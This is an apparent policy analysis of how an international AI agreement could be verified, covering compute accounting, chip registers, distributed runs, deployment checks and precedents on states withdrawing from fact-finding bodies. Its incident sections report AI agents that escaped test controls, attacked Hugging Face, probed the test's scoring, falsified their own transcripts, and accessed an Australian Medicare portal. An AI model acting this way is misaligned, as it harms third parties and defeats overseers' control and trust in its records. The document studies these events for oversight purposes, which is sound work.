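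Choi and colleagues had proposed further tests in 2023, but in July 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed the detection of forged code and data among the unsolved problems. By then, developers had released a limited tool that certifies which code and data produced a model, and the UK's AI Security Institute had piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy non-profit. That pilot relied on security features in existing chips, and the partners wanted it to work. A government that wanted to cheat would hold the chips itself and could look for flaws in them. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities for 2024 alone in its own and its rival AMD's versions of such features.

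The trusted cluster is a further obstacle because American and Chinese officials would both have to believe that no company that designed or made its parts had hidden a back door in them. Scher and Thiergart think this might take years of joint work, although they accept that several layers of ordinary physical security might be enough.

### Which methods have to be in place beforehand

Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of methods that could verify compliance on its own if fully developed.

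| Layer | How it works | Value to a commission that arrives after the run |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | None unless the features were working during the run |
| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | None unless someone had installed them |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, heat and similar signals, and separate chips re-run parts of the declared work | No past readings without meters, but re-running is possible if the developer kept its files |
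| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Some, though staff are more likely to talk to people they already know |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Available at once |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Depends on what they collected and will share |

A commission that starts work after an accusation must therefore rely on people, other governments' intelligence and whatever the developer saved. It can install taps and meters, but these will record only what happens afterwards. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They think the three layers that depend on people would be easier to set up quickly, but are unsure how well they would work.

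Meters would help most in a dispute like the one between A and B, in which B says that its data centre was only serving customers. B could respond with compute accounting, which means showing that permitted work left too little chip time for a violation. In 90 days, 10,000 chips provide 900,000 chip-days. At 50 per cent utilisation, a run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 579,000 of them. B could therefore rule out the run by proving that its chips spent just over 321,000 chip-days, or 36 per cent of the total, on customers' work. A more suspicious inspector might assume that the secret run used the chips at full speed, and would then want proof for 68 per cent.

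B could cheat by exaggerating how much time the customers' work took. Baker and colleagues would look for declared work that ran suspiciously slowly, chips that drew more power than the work required, and physical signals that did not match the work. All three checks need detailed readings from the time of the run, so a monthly electricity bill would be too coarse. The estimates also have a margin of error, so the method suits agreements in which a small amount of unexplained computing does not matter.

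Scher and Thiergart estimated how soon governments could have each method ready. They thought registers of chips, registers of training transcripts and physical chip counts faced no major technical obstacle and would take less than a year. They expected partial re-running to require some innovation and take one to five years, and secure processors that sit beside existing AI chips and monitor them to take two to five years. They also estimated less than a year for compute accounting, which looks optimistic because compute accounting relies partly on re-running to confirm what the chips were doing.

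They wrote in November 2024, called most of these estimates quick and expressed low confidence in them. They also assumed worldwide political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. No government has yet made that kind of effort, so the one-year methods may not be ready yet. The registers are mostly record-keeping, though, and are what a later inquiry would need most.

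### Hidden sites and scattered runs

An inquiry could do little if investigators didn't know which building to visit. A hall with 5,000 H100s, running at 40 per cent utilisation, would pass 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 145 days. It would need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, but its power use may not make it stand out. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts. Satellites can photograph the hall but are unlikely to show whether it contains AI chips.

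Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for the buildings that house them. Fewer than twenty plants make the most advanced chips. If a manufacturer's records show that a state's companies bought 100,000 chips and inspectors can find only 95,000, the commission can ask about the other 5,000 without knowing where they are. The obvious gap is smuggled chips, which nobody registered to their real owners. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China through 2025 would fill 132 halls of 5,000 H100s each.

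A state could also divide one run among many sites. Scher and Thiergart describe a run on 100,000 chips split evenly among 20 data centres, and suppose that the split adds 30 per cent to the cost, which a government could easily afford. At 40 per cent utilisation and with that penalty, the 20 sites together would pass the threshold in just over nine days. An investigator allowed into only one of them would find about a twentieth of the computing and could truthfully report that nothing there came near the threshold. The commission would need the right to follow the run from site to site, and some of the sites might be in countries that had not accepted its authority. Checkpoints are especially valuable in this case because they capture the whole model, wherever the chips were.

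Operators could make such a run much harder by wiring chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry the text that customers send and receive, but not the corrections that chips constantly exchange during a large training run. Inspectors could check the wiring and watch it with cameras, without seeing any code. This precaution too has to be in place before the run. Scher and Thiergart consider it one of the best options if governments need verification soon, but warn that better methods of distributed training could defeat it.

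### Training that looks like ordinary use

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Developers now use this method heavily to teach models to reason and write software. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, and its power use closely resembles that of answering customers' questions. An inquiry would then find it harder to disprove B's claim that it was only serving customers.

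The agreement would also have to specify whether the attempts count towards the threshold. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters produces 10 trillion tokens of attempts and then trains on the best 2 trillion. The training steps take 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the attempts bring the total to 2.2 × 10²⁴, nearly three times as much. If the attempts didn't count, a developer could do most of its computing outside the limit.

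Shavit's best defence against forgery is weaker when the model creates its training data during the run, because the developer cannot deposit a fingerprint of that data in advance. The developer can save the attempts, scores and random choices as it goes, which would still let inspectors repeat selected parts of the run, but it would not have committed to those records beforehand.

The fingerprints stored on the chips would be more useful. A model that only serves customers does not change, so its fingerprints should keep matching the same finished model. If the parameters changed every few days, someone was training the model, regardless of the power readings. An honest developer might have a good explanation, such as a routine update, but it would have to produce the transcript.

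### A threshold that goes stale

Even if a commission proved that a run stayed below the limit, other governments might still worry about the model. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years. Under a fixed threshold, the developers of the two later runs would break no rule and would not have to declare them.

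The parties could lower the threshold every year, but smaller runs are harder to find. Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, the number is 771 if the run took about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 3,000 if it was a quarter of that size, and more than 24,000 if it was the size of the one that produced GPT-3 in 2020. If the threshold fell far enough, the inspectors would also have to visit universities and small companies.

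Baker and colleagues do not expect any limit on a particular level of ability to last indefinitely. They would focus verification on the newest and most capable models, to give governments time to prepare defences before others can build equivalent models cheaply. A three-year inquiry, like the one into the sarin attacks on Ltamenah, would use up most of that time. If the computing needed to build an equivalent model fell to a third each year, a developer could by then build one with about a twenty-seventh of the original amount.

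## What could an inquiry establish about deployment?

A large training run occupies a building for weeks, but a developer can deploy a finished model in an afternoon on a few racks of chips. An inquiry could learn a good deal about a model that the public uses, because anyone can send it questions. If only the developer's staff use the model, nearly all the evidence is in the developer's systems.

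### What the body would have to prove

Suppose B has promised that its developers will not deploy a new model until outside experts have tested it, and that every deployed model will run behind a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. A alleges that a company in B broke both promises in March.

The body would have to establish which model was in use, who was using it and which safeguards were in place. The company may have tested one version and deployed another, or left the filter on for customers but switched it off for its staff or a government agency. Staff may also have used the model inside the company before the experts tested it.

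### Testing a public model from outside

Investigators can send the deployed model test queries and compare its answers with those of the version the company registered. They need many answers, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and its answers to the same question can vary. Suppose the registered model says yes to a question 60 per cent of the time and the deployed one does so 50 per cent of the time. With about 210 answers, investigators would detect the difference nine times out of ten, if they accept a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm. If the deployed model said yes 58 per cent of the time, they would need about 5,200 answers.

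This is affordable, but a difference does not prove that the company swapped models. It may have compressed the model to save money, or changed the hidden instructions that precede every conversation.

Investigators can check the filter by asking for things it should block, but the result holds only for the accounts they use. If the company turned the filter off for one customer in a thousand, investigators with 100 randomly chosen accounts would have less than a 10 per cent chance of finding out. They would need about 3,000 accounts for a 95 per cent chance. If only B's army received the unfiltered version, investigators could not find it by testing ordinary accounts, however many they used.

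Queries sent in June also provide no direct evidence about March. To check March, investigators need conversations that customers saved at the time. Baker and colleagues outline ways to make a model repeat its answers exactly despite small differences between machines. An investigator could then re-run a saved conversation and see whether the registered model gives the same reply, but only if the company had kept the settings and random numbers it used.

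### Internal use leaves fewer traces

If only staff use a model, no outside customers can save its answers, and the model may need very little hardware. A hundred H100s running a 70-billion-parameter model at 20 per cent utilisation could produce about 12 billion tokens a day. The proposals by Baker and colleagues cover only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so they would not cover internal use on this scale.

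The company could deposit a fingerprint of each model's parameters before first use, so investigators could later compare it with the files on the company's machines. But every update changes the fingerprint, and the filter is usually a separate program, which the fingerprint doesn't cover. In July 2026 OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it also offers to the public, in internal tests with the cyber filters deliberately switched off, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A fingerprint of the parameters alone would not have revealed that the filters were off.

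Hardware attestation, a chip's signed report of what it is running, could show that a particular file was actually in use. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip loads software or a model, it calculates a fingerprint of what it loaded and signs it with the key. An outsider can then check the signature and look up the fingerprint in the register. The report would not identify the person typing the questions, and a filter running on another computer would need its own report. The company could also use chips without the feature. Some versions of the necessary security features are already common, but Baker and colleagues warn that states might have to replace insecure chips.

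Access logs would fill part of the gap, since they record which account used which model and when. Investigators could ask for these details and the filter's settings without reading anyone's conversations. But access logs are as easy to edit or delete as the logs of a training run, and several people can share an account.

Independent experts can test what a model can do, but this seldom reveals what staff have already done with it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers have often received only the final version, shortly before release. By then, the company may have been using earlier versions for months. Apollo, which specialises in testing whether models deceive their developers, adds that the risk also depends on the company's own controls, which outsiders don't see when they test only the model.

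### The inquiries into the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running software on their own, escaped the controls on an OpenAI cybersecurity test. They attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. No treaty required OpenAI to let anyone in to investigate, so the investigation that followed is the closest thing in AI to an inquiry by ad hoc consent.

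Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July, but still did not know who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). A government making an allegation under an AI agreement could easily be in the same position, with good records of the damage but no way to identify who caused it.

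OpenAI did not initially know that its models were responsible either. It explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not grasp what this meant. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its agents. It linked them to the Hugging Face incident the next day and made this public on 21 July. If a foreign government had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its models were responsible, the company could have said no in good faith.

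OpenAI then investigated with help from advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. It separately invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate on its premises. They first arrived on 29 July, ten days after the alert, and published their report on 26 August.

The three investigators spent six days on site over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems, and they could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

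At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much broader set. To check how complete this set was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each. They estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. An AI commission could use the same check, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and a dishonest company could defeat the check by removing the same agents from both.

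OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreed scope was seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded how well the safeguards worked, which would be the central question under a deployment commitment. It also excluded how far the intrusion went and how good OpenAI's own investigation was.

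Within these limits, the investigators established that about 1,200 agents had communicated even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and Redwood also concluded that most of the agents were apparently trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, whereas OpenAI's early account, as relayed by the technology news site The Decoder, was that they broke in to steal solutions to the test.

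The agents had tried to falsify their own records, and at least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsifications. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out, because OpenAI copied the messages only after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

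Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although it was one of the two models under investigation. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had lied. A commission would have the same problem with a large case, and China would be unlikely to accept findings that relied on an American company's model.

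OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. More troubling, METR admits that its investigators worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their editing decisions. The investigators stand by their findings. But any investigator who needs the next invitation has a reason to be lenient with the company, and so would a commission that relied on ad hoc consent.

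### The Australian Medicare portal

The other case moved much more slowly. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into an Australian statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI apparently discovered the intrusion only in August and told the government in September, and a parliamentary hearing followed in October.

Hugging Face had noticed the intruder itself and could save the evidence. The Australian government seems to have learnt of the access from the company responsible, about three months late. If the portal kept its logs for 90 days, an entry from 15 June would have disappeared on 13 September, perhaps before anyone knew to save it. Australia would then have to rely on OpenAI's logs to check OpenAI's statement that it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records.

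An AI agreement could set a deadline for reporting incidents, but if the deadline ran from the day of discovery, a company that looked less carefully would have longer to report. A company couldn't meet a deadline that ran from the day of the incident if nobody had noticed the incident. The agreement could instead require companies to keep their logs for a year or more, whether or not they suspect an incident.

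Australian parliamentary committees can have the power to summon witnesses and demand documents, while METR could only request evidence. Anyone who refuses without good reason or lies risks a fine or up to six months in prison, and punishing a witness for testifying is an offence. OpenAI kept its own response outside METR's inquiry into the July attack, but a committee with these powers could ask who at OpenAI knew what in August and why the government heard only in September.

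But most of OpenAI's engineers and records are in the United States, where an Australian summons has little practical force. Members of parliament are also unlikely to read a thousand transcripts. American authorities are best able to force OpenAI to hand over records. California has sued the company, and the state's attorney general describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit lets the state demand documents and question employees under oath. A foreign government would need American help to get the same evidence.

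### Evaluators inside the companies

Both cases began inside a company, long before any outsider could have examined them. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who work in an AI company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun work at the company. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire for a pilot. Some of the visits are short. For example, Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

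The terms differ considerably. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes those at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* give the fullest account for OpenAI, covering its terms with Apollo.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
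|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Three people for six days | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Seven questions about one incident | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to undermine controls on them |
| Contact with staff | Researchers made available on request | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names |
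| What the company withholds | The main model and direct access to its systems | Customer data, legal advice and, usually, model designs | Whatever it considers infeasible, insecure or commercially secret to share |
| What it can cut from reports | Any non-public information | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's pilot and its choice of partners but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. The table supports him, since a company does not normally choose which colleagues an employee can talk to. He also quotes a condition that would seriously weaken an inquiry, under which Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm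 something, Apollo can at least report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Employees may be cautious in any case. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC report, says two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the dismissals give other staff a reason to say less.

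Financial ties between evaluators and developers are another difficulty. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on it financially. Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator, is too large to depend on it, but Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

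Even an inquiry with generous access would not establish everything needed to verify a treaty. METR's team at Anthropic cannot see customer data, so it could not easily establish which customers were using a model or whether one of them was a foreign army. It could be very useful for checking internal deployment, because it is there while staff use the models and does not have to reconstruct events months later.

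Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank cannot remove them. An AI company that ended its evaluators' access would break a public promise and perhaps a contract, but no foreign government could enforce either. Under a treaty, B would owe A access and would need a law requiring its companies to provide it. If a company refused, A could hold B responsible.

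Treaty inspectors would probably see less than METR does at Anthropic, because B would not want people A trusts to spend months in its leading laboratory. B might prefer evaluators from its own country who report to both governments. A would then have to decide how far to trust them, much as Beijing would have to decide today whether to believe an American non-profit's report on an American company.

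## What happens in law when a state withdraws its acceptance?

A state that has accepted a fact-finding body can withdraw its acceptance, just as an AI company can dismiss its outside evaluators. Russia withdrew its acceptance of the Commission in October 2019 with a short diplomatic note. Article 90 has no rule on withdrawal, so the legal effect of such a note depends on general treaty law and on the rulings of international courts that have faced the same problem.

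### How Russia left

The Soviet Union accepted the Commission's competence in 1989, a few months after its troops left Afghanistan, as Krivenko notes in *What does Russia’s withdrawal from the jurisdiction of the International Fact-Finding Commission*. Russia took over the declaration when the Soviet Union broke up.

On 16 October 2019 President Vladimir Putin signed an order to withdraw the declaration and sent a bill to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. The Russian embassy in Switzerland sent its note on 22 October, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the withdrawal of the declaration to Protocol Additional* (2019), while Switzerland dates it to 23 October. The Duma passed the bill a day later, and Putin signed it into law on 12 November (UNIAN, 2019). Russia had therefore notified Switzerland before its own parliament voted. It still needed the law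 domestically because the Soviet parliament had made the declaration by resolution, which only a federal law could repeal (Interfax, *Putin calls for repealing recognition of International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission*).

According to the note attached to the bill, the Commission had hardly functioned since 1991, Russia paid towards its budget every year without having a member on it, and "dishonest states" might abuse the Commission's powers for political ends. The Foreign Ministry added that most parties to the Protocol had never accepted the Commission's competence. It emphasized that Russia remained in the Protocol and could still cooperate with the Commission case by case, with the consent of the states concerned.

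The complaint about disuse was accurate, although Russia had contributed to it by refusing the Commission's offer over the Kerch Strait. The complaint also fits badly with the fear of abuse, because a commission that never works can't do much harm. Leonid Slutsky, who chaired the Duma's foreign affairs committee, spoke of the "hypothetical possibility of its use for international escalation" (Interfax's *Duma refuses to recognize commission investigating humanitarian law violations during conflicts*). Putin's order cited exceptional circumstances "requiring urgent action", according to Bloomberg's *Putin Pulls Russia Out of Convention on War-Crime Probes*, but 28 years of inactivity don't explain the urgency. A more likely motive is that the Commission had started to work. It had sent its first team to eastern Ukraine in 2017, and other accepting states could have used Russia's declaration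 against it. But the official explanations do not mention Ukraine, so this is a guess.

The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions* (2019) records only the withdrawal of Russia's declaration. A treaty database run by the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO's *First Protocol of 1949 Geneva Conventions*, still lists Russia as a party to the Protocol. Some press reports got this wrong. Soldatkin's Reuters story, *Russia's Putin revokes Geneva convention protocol on war crimes victims* (2019), said that Putin had revoked the Protocol itself, and Bloomberg reported a withdrawal from it. Yet the Reuters story also quotes the subject of Putin's letter, the "recall of the statement made at the ratification".

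After withdrawing its acceptance, Russia still had to obey every rule in the Protocol on protecting civilians. The withdrawal only ended other states' standing right to have its conduct investigated. Under an AI agreement with an optional commission, a government could likewise remain bound by its promise to declare large training runs after withdrawing its consent to inquiries into whether it had done so.

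### What changed between Russia and Ukraine

Ukraine had accepted the Commission's competence in 1990, so until October 2019 either country could have requested an inquiry into the other's conduct without further consent. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, the Commission needed Russia's agreement for an inquiry, and neither government answered its offers.

The withdrawal may not have prevented an inquiry into the invasion. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and backed armed groups in eastern Ukraine from that year, and both states' declarations stood for more than five years of that conflict. Yet neither state is publicly known to have made a request, and neither requested the Commission's two investigations. Russia would have known about any request against it, and in 2019 it complained that nobody had used the Commission for its intended purpose. A confidential request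 that came to nothing is therefore possible but unlikely.

Ukraine could have requested a formal inquiry into the mine near Pryshyb in 2017, because Russia did not withdraw its acceptance of the Commission's competence until 2019. Braverman overlooks this missed opportunity. She argues that the 2017 investigation could not have been a formal inquiry without Russia's consent, because Russia did not recognise the Commission's competence, but her own footnote dates the withdrawal to 2019.

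Ukraine would have faced a different obstacle, because the declarations cover only conflicts between states and Russia denied that it was fighting in eastern Ukraine. Krivenko pointed out in 2019 that the withdrawal would matter for Ukraine only if the conflict there counted as international. Any request before 2022 would probably have begun with a long argument over whether it did. After the Russian army openly crossed the border in 2022, nobody could seriously dispute that the conflict was international, but Russia had already withdrawn its declaration.

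If Russia's declaration had still been in force in 2022, any of the other 75 accepting states could have requested an inquiry without asking Russia or Ukraine, even if Ukraine had again made no request. Many of the 45 states that invoked the OSCE's Moscow Mechanism that March, including Britain, Germany and Canada, had accepted the Commission. They might still have preferred the OSCE, because Russia could have kept the Commission's findings secret. The withdrawal took away a legal right that other governments had ignored for years and would probably have continued to ignore.

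### Can a state leave at once?

The Swiss notice gives no effective date for Russia's withdrawal. It also reports that Angola had joined Additional Protocol II, which covers civil wars, and that Angola's membership would begin six months later, as that protocol provides. Article 90 has no comparable rule for ending a declaration.

If a state denounces (formally leaves) the whole of Additional Protocol I, a treaty on the laws of war, the denunciation takes effect after one year under Article 99. If the state is at war or occupying territory when that year ends, the denunciation does not take effect until the war or occupation is over. The state remains responsible for what it did before the denunciation took effect.

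The general rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. Under Article 56, a state may leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Under Article 70, a state no longer has to perform the treaty after it leaves, but leaving does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that the treaty has already created.

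Neither article settles Russia's case. The Vienna Convention applies only to treaties concluded after it took effect in 1980, and a declaration is not itself a treaty. Courts nevertheless borrow from the convention, because they regard much of it as a statement of rules that bind all states anyway. Depending on what one borrows, Russia's withdrawal could have taken effect on any of three dates:

- If a state may revoke a voluntary declaration whenever it likes, the withdrawal took effect on 23 October 2019.
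- If a state must give twelve months' notice, as under Article 56, the withdrawal took effect on 23 October 2020, still sixteen months before the full-scale invasion.
- If Article 99 also covers declarations, the withdrawal could not take effect while Russia occupied Crimea. The Commission would then have been competent in 2022 and still would be today.

The third reading is unlikely to be right. Article 99 mentions only denunciation of the Protocol, and published counts of accepting states have left Russia out since 2019. But if the third reading is wrong, the result is strange, because a government at war cannot escape the Protocol's ban on bombing hospitals, yet it can send a letter ending the Commission's authority to investigate the bombing.

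### The United States and Nicaragua

The International Court of Justice, whose optional clause was the model for Article 90, faced a hurried withdrawal in 1984. The United States was supporting rebels against Nicaragua's government and had helped to mine the country's harbours. On 6 April, apparently expecting Nicaragua to sue, it told the UN secretary-general that its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction no longer covered disputes with Central American states. The change was to take effect immediately and last two years. Nicaragua sued on 9 April.

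In its 1946 declaration, the United States had promised to give six months' notice before ending its acceptance. It now argued that it was only changing the declaration. It also argued that reciprocity allowed it to act as quickly as Nicaragua could, because Nicaragua's declaration had no notice period.

The Court rejected both arguments in November 1984. It held that the promise of six months' notice applied even to a change as important as this one. It also held that reciprocity concerned the disputes that two declarations cover, and did not let one state rely on the other's freedom to withdraw. The Court doubted that Nicaragua could withdraw at once, because it thought good faith required "a reasonable time" for withdrawing a declaration of indefinite duration. It said three days would not be enough.

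The United States stopped taking part in the case in January 1985. That October it gave six months' notice that it was ending its acceptance altogether, effective April 1986. The Court ruled against the United States on most of Nicaragua's claims two months after the acceptance ended.

The Court could still rule because of a principle from an earlier case, Nottebohm. Guatemala had taken the property there of Friedrich Nottebohm, a German-born businessman, during and after the Second World War. Liechtenstein, whose nationality he had acquired, sued Guatemala in December 1951. Guatemala's five-year declaration expired about six weeks later. In 1953 the Court held that the expiry could not remove the jurisdiction it had when the case began. Liechtenstein eventually lost on other grounds.

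The Nottebohm rule does not help a state that sues after the other state has withdrawn or narrowed its acceptance. In May 1994 Canada changed its declaration to exclude disputes over its measures to protect fish stocks in part of the north-west Atlantic. It had reserved the right to make such changes with immediate effect. Ten months later Canadian officers seized a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, outside Canada's fishing zone, and in 1998 the Court held that it could not hear Spain's complaint. Canada succeeded where the United States had failed because it had reserved this right and used it well before the incident. A government planning a secret training run could likewise reserve the right to withdraw immediately and use it well before the run began.

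### The African Court: leaving after being sued

Withdrawals have been more common at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. Individuals and charities can sue a state there only if the state has made a separate declaration allowing it. Five of the twelve states that made this declaration have withdrawn it. Other states and the African Union's human rights commission can still sue those five, according to RFK Human Rights' *Tunisia Fact Sheet* (2025), so a withdrawal ends only part of the court's authority.

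Rwanda was the first state to withdraw. Victoire Ingabire, an opposition leader whom Rwandan courts had sentenced to 15 years in prison, sued it in October 2014. The court scheduled a hearing for 4 March 2016. On 1 March Rwanda told the court that it had withdrawn its declaration and asked it to suspend all cases against the country. Nobody appeared for Rwanda at the hearing.

The closest precedent for withdrawal from an optional commission may be the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights' June 2016 ruling in *Ingabire Victoire Umuhoza v. Republic of Rwanda*. The judges agreed unanimously that Rwanda could withdraw its declaration accepting cases from individuals, and that the withdrawal did not affect Ingabire's case. They reasoned that a declaration is a unilateral act, separate from the treaty that provides for it, so a state can revoke it and remain in the treaty. By nine votes to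 two, they held that the withdrawal would take effect only after a year, on 1 March 2017.

The judges took the one-year period partly from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which had refused to let Peru leave its jurisdiction with immediate effect. They also relied on Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, although they had held that the convention did not apply to Rwanda's declaration. Ingabire's case continued without Rwanda's participation, and in November 2017 the court found that Rwanda had violated her freedom of expression.

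The same notice requirement might not protect an AI commission. The judges in the 2016 ruling required notice mainly because Rwanda's declaration had given rights to individuals, who would otherwise lose them without warning. A declaration under an AI agreement would give rights only to other states. If those states had relied on it, for example by holding back their own training runs, they would have a good argument for notice. But a government that wanted to leave immediately could reply that the ruling was meant to protect individuals.

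Tanzania withdrew its acceptance in 2019, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire in 2020, and Tunisia in March 2025, according to the African Court Coalition. Côte d'Ivoire withdrew about a week after the court ordered it to suspend an arrest warrant for Guillaume Soro, a former prime minister who was running for president. Tunisia gave no official reason, according to International IDEA's *Tunisia withdraws individuals' and NGOs' access to African Court* (2025). Human Rights Watch (2025) pointed out that the families of detained Tunisian opposition figures had filed a case with the court in May 2023. Tunisia's withdrawal took effect a year after its notice, as the 2016 ruling requires.

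By July 2026, only seven of the African Union's 55 members let individuals sue directly in the African Court, according to Amnesty International's *Afrique : vingt ans après sa création, la Cour africaine* (2026). The court had by then completed more than 250 cases and found violations in almost 150 of them. The Commission is little used, and only Russia appears to have withdrawn its acceptance. Governments have little reason to leave a body that is rarely used, so stable membership would not show that an AI commission was working.

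Tardzenyuy argues in a 2026 article that the optional declaration was bound to undermine the African Court, because governments do not tolerate outside constraints unless something compels or persuades them. That seems too strong, since seven governments have kept their declarations. Tanzania has also begun discussing whether to restore its own, according to The Citizen's *Tanzania now moves to rejoin continental court*. The withdrawals are still discouraging for an AI commission, which would have fewer members and make more serious accusations against them.

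### What an AI agreement would have to settle

Drafters of an AI agreement could avoid much of this litigation by including a rule for withdrawing the declaration itself. Existing rules differ most in how they treat conduct before the withdrawal.

| Body | Notice | Cases already begun | New cases about earlier conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| International Court of Justice | Whatever the declaration provides, otherwise probably a reasonable time | Continue | Not under the old declaration |
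| African Court (suits by individuals) | One year | Continue | The 2016 ruling did not decide |
| International Criminal Court | One year | Continue | Disputed |

A notice period prevents a government that hears of a coming accusation from leaving before its accuser can file it. With a year's notice, the other parties have time to make any request they have been putting off. Burundi gave notice in October 2016 that it was leaving the International Criminal Court, and the court's judges authorised an investigation two days before the notice period ended. The period also gives the leaving government time to change its mind. Gambia and Hungary reversed their withdrawals from the court, as Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries’ Withdrawal From ICC Betrays Victims* (2026) notes.

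A notice period is less effective against a government that plans ahead. Russia withdrew its acceptance 28 months before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so even a two-year notice period would have expired before the invasion began. A longer period would also discourage states from accepting at all, particularly for AI, where nobody can predict the technology two years ahead.

Drafters could instead postpone an exit for as long as a crisis lasts. Under the convention banning anti-personnel mines, a withdrawal takes effect after six months, but not while the leaving state is at war. Ukraine, which needed mines against Russia, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although the convention does not provide for suspension (Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*). A desperate government may therefore ignore a strict exit rule rather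 than stay in the agreement.

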